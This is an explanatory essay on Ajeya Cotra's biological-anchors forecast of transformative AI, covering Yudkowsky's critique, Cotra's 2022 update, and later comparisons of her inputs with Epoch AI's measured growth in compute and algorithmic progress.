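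GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and its successors are far better, so Yudkowsky's guess was a poor guide to where progress would stop. It is harder to say whether he was wrong about scale alone. The closest thing to a test is GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it was released in February 2025. OpenAI had improved it mainly by scaling up the training on text. By OpenAI's figures, it solved 37% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students, up from 9% for the earlier GPT-4o, which is a large gain where Yudkowsky expected little. But o3-mini, a cheaper model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, solved 87%.

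Leading models since then have combined text prediction with this later kind of training, so their progress can't show how far text prediction alone would have gone. Yudkowsky also had in mind a brain-sized network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which is far larger than any leading model whose size is public. The stronger form of his claim, that the original recipe would stall short of human intelligence, remains untested.

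### "Useless" and "too late"

Yudkowsky had called Cotra's estimate both worthless and predictably too late. His "OpenPhil" character objects that these claims are inconsistent. If better methods are bound to produce AGI with less compute than Cotra's route, her estimate is informative because it sets an upper bound. If her route might fail, AGI could take more compute than she thought, and nobody can say that her date is too late.

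Yudkowsky conceded that there was "some justice" in this and separated two claims. He now wrote that the method reveals almost nothing about when AGI will arrive. He still expected it sooner than Cotra's distribution suggests, but he said this belief came from his own picture of AI. He repeated the distinction in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a LessWrong thread he started in December 2025. There he summed up his reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know", and as "too long" only if somebody insisted on a direction.

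The concession weakens his own position, because a worthless estimate is no evidence for an earlier date. His expectation needs separate support, and the essay offers little. He sketched one argument for people who insist on using biology. When researchers know nothing, repeating evolution may be the way to get a mind with the least computation. As they learn more, the computation required falls towards that of a single brain, and gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, had already reduced it by about ten orders of magnitude. He called this "a clever argument" for people who would go on making the same mistakes. Kokotajlo replied that Cotra's framework already took this approach, and that anybody who disliked her anchors could do as he did and enter their own probabilities for the training requirement.

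Yudkowsky was more persuasive about what uncertainty implies. Another of his characters, Humbali, argues that anyone unsure of an early date should move towards 2050, since a wider spread of dates is humbler. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. It is spread far more widely than Cotra's, yet it implies about a 99% chance of no AGI in the next thousand years, which is extremely confident. So doubting one's own forecast is not a reason to adopt Cotra's, unless her method has merit of its own. Karnofsky did not defend Humbali's argument, and Yudkowsky said Open Philanthropy had never made it.

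### Always thirty years away

Cotra's median arrival date was about 30 years after she published her report. Yudkowsky connected this with Platt's Law, the writer Charles Platt's observation that forecasts always put strong AI 30 years ahead. If the law holds, forecasters may be adjusting their assumptions until the answer sounds reasonable. Yudkowsky joked that he had been wondering which adjustable setting had let Cotra's model produce 30 years so exactly.

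Barnett tested the law on past forecasts that the research group AI Impacts had collected. He drew a line 30 years after the date of each forecast and judged by eye that the law did well for something half in jest. Karnofsky disagreed, so Barnett fitted a regression line. With all the forecasts included, the line was not close to Platt's, and it implied that a forecast made in 2020 would give a date more than 30 years away. Barnett then removed every forecast of a date after 2100, a cut-off he called arbitrary. The new line was closer to Platt's, and the median forecast gave a date 25 years away.

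Leaving out a few very distant dates can keep them from distorting a regression, but removing only the latest dates is bound to make the typical forecast look nearer. The data support a looser law, that people tend to place AGI a few decades away.

Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports a different check on the suspicion that Cotra had tuned her model. He changed the weights on the anchors, cut the spending ceiling from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, and assumed slower economic growth, faster algorithmic progress and slower hardware progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Some of these changes cancel each other out, so this is a weak test, but it suggests that no single convenient setting produced the date. Alexander was still uneasy that four of the six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050, close to what forecasters and surveyed experts were already predicting.

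Kokotajlo thought Platt's Law was very important to Yudkowsky's case, as evidence that bias had driven Cotra's choices. Adam Shimi thought the case would be just as strong without Platt's Law. Shimi was right about the logic, because the arguments about undiscovered knowledge and about methods that need less compute would apply equally to a forecast of 2035 or 2090.

Karnofsky did not mind the comparison with Moravec, who in 1988 had forecast human-level AI between 2010 and 2020. Most people at the time assumed it was nowhere near. Karnofsky argued that even if it arrived in 2060, Moravec's forecast would have been more useful than that assumption. The forecast would look better still if Yudkowsky was right that human-level AI would arrive sooner.

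Several commenters added that Yudkowsky had misdescribed Moravec's forecast. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030, and his book predicts "human equivalence in 40 years", or about 2028. In 2026, Alexander described the debate on Astral Codex Ten as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Moravec's date is at the early end of that range, so at least one forecast that Yudkowsky cited as a failure may prove roughly right. That would not show that its reasoning was sound, since Moravec had left out what training would require.

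### Nature's lead over engineers

Alexander tried to settle the dispute in February 2022. He first made the case against Cotra with a parody, in which a Victorian scientist sees that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once they are as big as the Moon. The largest ship of 1858 was about 200 metres long, and ships were doubling in length every 18 years or so. Using these figures and a wrong one for the Moon's size, the scientist predicts space travel in 2052. Alexander admitted to fudging the numbers to get that year. The scientist's mistake is to extrapolate ship length, which is easy to measure, when the obstacle is that nobody understands rockets.

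He then wrote that Cotra would probably answer that computation can substitute for understanding in a way that the size of a ship cannot. With enough computation, a program could play perfect Go by searching every possible game, and a researcher who knew nothing about minds could rerun evolution. On this view, learning how to build AI means finding ways to use less computation to do what is already possible, which Cotra's model counts as algorithmic progress.

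Alexander gave the report some weight because of two assumptions. The first, which he took from Shulman, is that more computation reliably leads to progress in AI, because researchers find new methods once they have the hardware to try them. The second is that the things people make are usually within a few orders of magnitude of nature's in efficiency. Christiano had compared a number of evolved and engineered systems for Cotra and found that nature was usually ahead by about that much. Alexander knew this was rough, since the estimates of nature's lead spanned five orders of magnitude and the lead changes over time. Solar power, for example, was several orders of magnitude worse a few decades ago. He wrote of the report, "I do not make an update of literally zero upon reading it", but it hardly changed his view because its median was close to what he already believed.

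Cotra relied on the comparison when she assumed that a transformative model would take ten times as much computation to run as a brain, and her dates are sensitive to that assumption. In her formula, a model ten times larger needs about 60 times as much computation to train. With her other inputs unchanged, the median requirement for the medium-horizon anchor then becomes affordable in about 2057 instead of 2044. If the model can be ten times smaller, the year is about 2038.

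Shah, who works on AI safety at DeepMind, defended the approach in the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He called it the worst way to predict timelines except for all the others tried. He worried most about the idea that nature's lead over human engineers is about the same in different fields at any one time. He found this strange because evolution and engineers work so differently, and he called the support for it "very small and fragile" because it rested on an eight-page document.

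Shah also said that, to convince him, somebody would have to fix the rules for choosing what to measure, compare more artefacts, and repeat the exercise for 1950 or 2000 to see whether the gap was similar across fields then too. They would also have to explain why the brain should determine the model's size rather than, for example, the computation used to train it. He could imagine a theory behind the pattern. If evolution and engineers are both far from the best possible design, the difference between them might depend mostly on how much of the space of designs each has searched, whatever the field. Nobody had done this work, and Shah thought the few people able to do it had better uses for their time.

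Another commenter asked why an argument this weak should change anyone's view, even if it was the best available. The commenter argued that weak arguments exist for every possible date, so finding one for 2050 is hardly evidence for 2050. Shah agreed that this would hold for an argument with almost no chance of being right. But he gave Cotra's framework a "medium" chance of being a good way to think about the subject, and expected many of its details to change.

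## Why did Cotra shorten her forecast, and which inputs proved wrong?

In August 2022 Cotra published new probabilities for TAI. Her median moved ten years earlier, and her probability of TAI by 2036 more than doubled.

| | 2020 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| TAI by 2030 | about 8% (model result) | 15% |
| TAI by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| TAI by 2050 | about 50% | 60% |
| Median year | about 2050 | about 2040 |

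Cotra raised her probability that TAI would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She calculated that, to justify so large a change, everything she had learned since 2020 would have to be about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. She said that most of the change came from thinking more and talking to people, and less of it from events.

### Why the date moved

Cotra's first reason was that she had lowered the bar for TAI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most AI research would be enough. If human researchers were ten years away from building an AI scientist, and AI systems made them ten times faster, they would need only one year. A model that automates one field should also be smaller than one that automates all of them.

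The lower bar also changed her view of the effective horizon. She had favoured long horizons mainly because she expected a transformative model to need to learn new skills about as efficiently as humans do. Since 2020 she had seen little evidence that anyone could train this ability with less compute than she had thought, but a model that only speeds up AI research might not need it. Such a model could learn from huge amounts of code, which shows most of the programmer's reasoning, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind it. It could also try many small changes to a training method and keep the ones that work. Cotra thanked Shulman and Kokotajlo, among others, for discussions of short-horizon training.

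Cotra therefore gave significant weight to a new anchor, the computation needed to scale up a language model to roughly the size of a brain. A language model's horizon is about one second, while her old short-horizon anchor averaged 32 seconds, so by her formula training under the new anchor takes about 1/32 as much computation.

Cotra also shortened her forecast because she had extrapolated spending and research progress as simple lines, which left out the extra investment that profitable AI products would attract and the share of research that AI systems might do before TAI arrived. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. Correcting only that input in her 2020 model makes the median requirement of the medium-horizon anchor affordable in about 2040 instead of 2044. Finally, deep learning had not stalled, and scores on some benchmarks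 had risen faster than forecasters predicted.

One commenter doubted that automating researchers would make AI research ten times faster. Most of the surprise on benchmarks came from two tests, MATH and MMLU, where fairly simple techniques combined with massive computation produced the record scores. If computation is the main constraint on AI research, replacing the humans will not speed it up that much. Cotra's example assumes that the main constraint is labour, and she offered little evidence for that.

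### Reasons for a later date

Cotra thought the reasons for a longer forecast were much weaker. One came from a 2022 DeepMind paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, usually called the Chinchilla paper. Her formula has training data growing with the number of parameters to the power 0.8, but the paper showed that it should grow in direct proportion. Because she based the model's size on the brain, more data per parameter meant that training would need more compute.

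A commenter thought this was backwards. Developers could still use the old recipe, so finding a more efficient one should only bring TAI closer. Another replied that the direction of the change depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. The date should move earlier if the forecaster asks how much computation is needed to reach a given level of performance, but later if the forecaster assumes a brain-sized model trained on the best amount of data for its size. Cotra did the second, but nothing in her formula shows that a transformative model would need the most efficient mix of size and data.

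She was also surprised that companies had not made more commercial use of language models, for instance as personal assistants or coding tools that people were excited about. This reason did not last, since ChatGPT came out that November and AI companies had annual revenues in the tens of billions of dollars by 2025, according to Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026).

Cotra still rejected some claims about early TAI. She did not expect a sudden jump when somebody discovers the core of intelligence, and she gave only about a 15% chance that training TAI would cost less than $10 billion. She also worried about biases in both directions. She might change her forecast too little, because a large change would make it look as though she had been unreasonable in 2020. But she could also change it too much, because most of her friends expected TAI soon and she had heard constant criticism that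 her dates were too late and hardly any that they were too early.

Commenters found it odd that the probability of TAI in the new forecast rises by 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only one point a year between 2040 and 2050. Under this forecast, if TAI had not arrived by 2036, it would have a 23% chance of arriving in the next four years. If it still had not arrived by 2040, it would have only a 20% chance of arriving in the next ten.

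Cotra replied that the boom in spending could not last. If TAI had not arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, developers would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle to spend much more, so each further year would add less. The commenter agreed that growth must eventually slow, but pointed out that she would have to be quite sure it slows around 2040. The commenter was right, since uncertainty about the timing would smooth out the drop. Cotra conceded that her numbers would probably shift if she thought about them more.

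### Her later views

In *AI Timelines* (2023), a written dialogue with Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, Cotra was still using a forecasting model based on computation. Around the start of 2025, she compared her dates with those of Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Her forecast was a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2031 or 2032, compared with about 5% and 10% for the same years in her 2020 model. The two forecasts are not quite comparable, because Greenblatt's milestone was well short of TAI. One reader thought the difference in milestones added about two years.

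By then Cotra deferred heavily to engineers at Redwood Research and at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. She thought they understood the arguments as deeply as she did and had far more experience with the newest systems. Redwood has since changed its expectations too. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), it expected faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, after previously expecting slightly slower progress. AI systems could handle easy-to-check software tasks around 20 times longer than those they could handle in METR's own tests. This fits Cotra's 2022 argument that programming would be among the first kinds of research work to be automated.

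### Measured growth

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a successor to Cotra's model. In his model, AI systems take over a growing share of research, which speeds up the development of later systems. He also modelled the period between AI that can do 20% of economic tasks and AI that can do all of them, and expected it to last about three years. According to Alexander, these changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

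John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements in 2025, and Alexander extended the comparison to Cotra's inputs on Astral Codex Ten in 2026. The key quantity is effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch's data |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | about 2.8x (implied) | 3.6x |
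| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

Alexander judged that the forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close. Cotra had guessed that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, and Epoch estimated that GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million. Neither forecaster had allowed for longer training runs, which explain some of the gap in the first row, but most of the error is in the second row.

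Cotra's median requirement is about 12 orders of magnitude above GPT-3. Without her limits on growth, effective compute would increase that much in about 22 years at 3.6x a year and in about 12 years at 10.7x, so the faster rate moves the date from 2042 to 2032.

The true gap may be wider. Crox put the growth rate in Davidson's interactive model at about 2.5x a year and the measured rate at about 12x. The trends Cotra assumed after 2025 for her medium-horizon anchor also multiply to only about 2.6x a year. At that rate, the 12 orders of magnitude would take nearly 29 years.

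Alexander concluded that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. This is true only if her cap on the total gain from algorithmic progress, which he did not mention, is also removed. For the medium-horizon anchor, the cap stops the requirement from falling below 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. With algorithmic progress of 3x a year, the requirement reaches that floor in 2026 instead of 2040, but nobody can afford that much computation until 2044, as before. Without the cap, the requirement becomes affordable between 2032 and 2033.

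### How one study misled the estimate

Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, which found a halving time of 16 months, a gain of about 1.7x a year. She also had Christiano's summary of a 2013 survey by Katja Grace, which put the halving time in six other fields at 13 to 36 months. Cotra then lowered the rate to about 1.3x a year. On a logarithmic scale, roughly two thirds of her error came from Hernandez and Brown's figure and the rest from her own adjustment.

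Alexander explained that later research found the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the simple ways to reduce the compute it required. The most advanced models of any year still have a lot of room for improvement. Hernandez and Brown had themselves found faster progress for some language models and game-playing systems. Cotra had reasoned that progress would be slower on harder tasks, but later evidence suggests it is faster.

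The 3x figure is uncertain. Epoch had few data points, combined different tests, and could not separate better algorithms from better training data. Some savings also depend on tuning a particular model and do not carry over to the next. Crox used 1.5x a year in his conservative scenario to allow for these criticisms.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips, measured by computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Epoch also found that progress in AI capabilities accelerated in 2025, helped by models trained to reason at length. These findings don't measure growth in training computation or algorithmic efficiency, but they show no sign of a slowdown.

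### Crox's date of 2030

Crox made two changes to Davidson's model, though Alexander attributed its 2030 date only to Epoch's numbers. Epoch's growth rates alone moved the date at which AI could do all economic tasks from about 2040 to late 2034. To get an earlier date, Crox also had to lower the training requirement.

Crox estimated how much AI research the systems of late 2024 could already automate. Davidson's model needs about six orders of magnitude more effective compute to go from automating 1% of tasks to 100%. Crox assumed that the 2024 systems had used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP and could do 2.5% of AI research. That puts full automation at 2 × 10³² FLOP, compared with Davidson's 10³⁶. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. Crox also built three scenarios with different assumptions, which gave 2026, 2027 to 2028, and 2035. His figure of 2030 is their average.

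The 2.5% share is the weak point in this estimate. Crox cited a METR test on which AI systems did as well as human researchers given about four hours, but he admitted that the share was hard to base on data and that using 0.25% or 15% instead would change the result substantially. His earliest scenario had AI automating every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened. The measured growth rates therefore support a date in the mid-2030s on Davidson's model, and any earlier date depends on a guess about how far AI has already progressed.

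Cotra's training requirement remains the hardest input to check. Alexander thought AI systems had ruled out her one-second horizon, because they can already do most tasks that take people seconds and yet are not AGI. But METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon is how long a model waits for feedback in training. A model that gets feedback every second may learn to do much longer tasks. Even growing 10.7x a year, effective compute would have reached only about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2026, below her short-horizon median of 10³¹. It would have passed the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ in about 2024, which makes that anchor look too low.

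### Was the answer chosen in advance?

A commenter on Alexander's retrospective suggested another explanation for the error, that social pressure might have determined Cotra's answer. In that case, if she had got algorithmic progress right, she would have adjusted something else. Alexander replied that he doubted this after looking closely, because she had only one suitable study to work from and most of her other inputs were about right. The commenter pointed to her 2022 update, in which she found several ways to reach an earlier date without simply raising the rate of algorithmic progress.

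Kokotajlo recalled changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the method could give 2030 or 2050 equally well, people didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo said that in his case, playing with the model had changed his intuitions. The evidence shows that Cotra could have chosen inputs that gave a different date, but not that she aimed for the one she got.

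### The forecast and Open Philanthropy's grants

Alexander wrote in *Biological Anchors* that the report was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. Yudkowsky went further in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* in December 2025. He believed that a median forecast of 30 years and a low estimate of the chance that AI would ruin the world had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding and crowded out saner views. He recalled its staff telling him that Cotra's report, and one by Carlsmith that put the risk at about 5%, represented the views that would decide whether his institute got money. He asked for evidence that anyone who disagreed had controlled substantial grants before ChatGPT.

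Shah, whose earlier research group the foundation had funded, agreed that "~30 year median timelines" fairly described the foundation's view around 2020. But he thought this had made little difference to its grants for technical research, because people usually prefer to work on scenarios with early AI, where they have more influence. He also remembered a staff member refusing to tell him what they believed, so that grantees would not copy it.

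Another respondent thought most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at earlier dates and higher risks than Yudkowsky described. He quoted a 2016 statement in which Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years above 10% and said this was important to how highly the foundation ranked the cause. The respondent argued that the foundation would have made very different grants under a policy of doing whatever was best if AI was more than 30 years away.

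Yudkowsky had said in advance that conceding a 10% chance would not excuse anyone. He compared anyone who did so to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who says it has a 10% chance of sinking within the week, while somebody else tries to get people into the lifeboats. He added that researchers funded "just in case" tend to write papers that do more harm than good.

The replies answer the narrower charge that the foundation made grants as if AI were 30 years away. Karnofsky made his statement four years before Cotra's report. Cotra wrote in 2022 that her shortened forecast should in theory shift money towards AI risk but would not in practice, because the foundation already wanted to spend more and lacked the capacity to find and evaluate grants. But nobody in the thread had good evidence about whether the foundation's public estimates made other people less worried.

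### Whose dates will look worse?

One participant in the thread doubted that Cotra's forecast had aged worse than Yudkowsky's. In 2017 Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030. In December 2022 he asked in a post whether a child conceived then would live to see kindergarten, which implies a date around 2028. Both were partly jokes, but the participant argued that people who make only joking predictions should not escape judgment when Cotra wrote a long report that anyone could check.

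The participant estimated that Cotra's 2050 median for transformative AI implied a date of about 2056 for an AI that could kill everyone and run the economy by itself. He thought Yudkowsky's forecast would prove better if such an AI arrived before 2037, and Cotra's if it arrived later. He gave a 55% chance to arrival before 2037. That cutoff favours Cotra, because the midpoint between her implied forecast and Yudkowsky's is about 2042. Yudkowsky answered that he had mainly said nobody knew when it would arrive. The participant replied that Yudkowsky had fiercely attacked the 2050 forecast but had hardly ever objected to very early ones.

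TAI has not yet arrived, and the participant noted that people can also err by expecting it too soon. The AI company Anthropic, for example, officially predicted a "country of geniuses in a data center" by early 2027. He expected such forecasts to prove much too early and thought Cotra would then deserve credit for having pushed against them.
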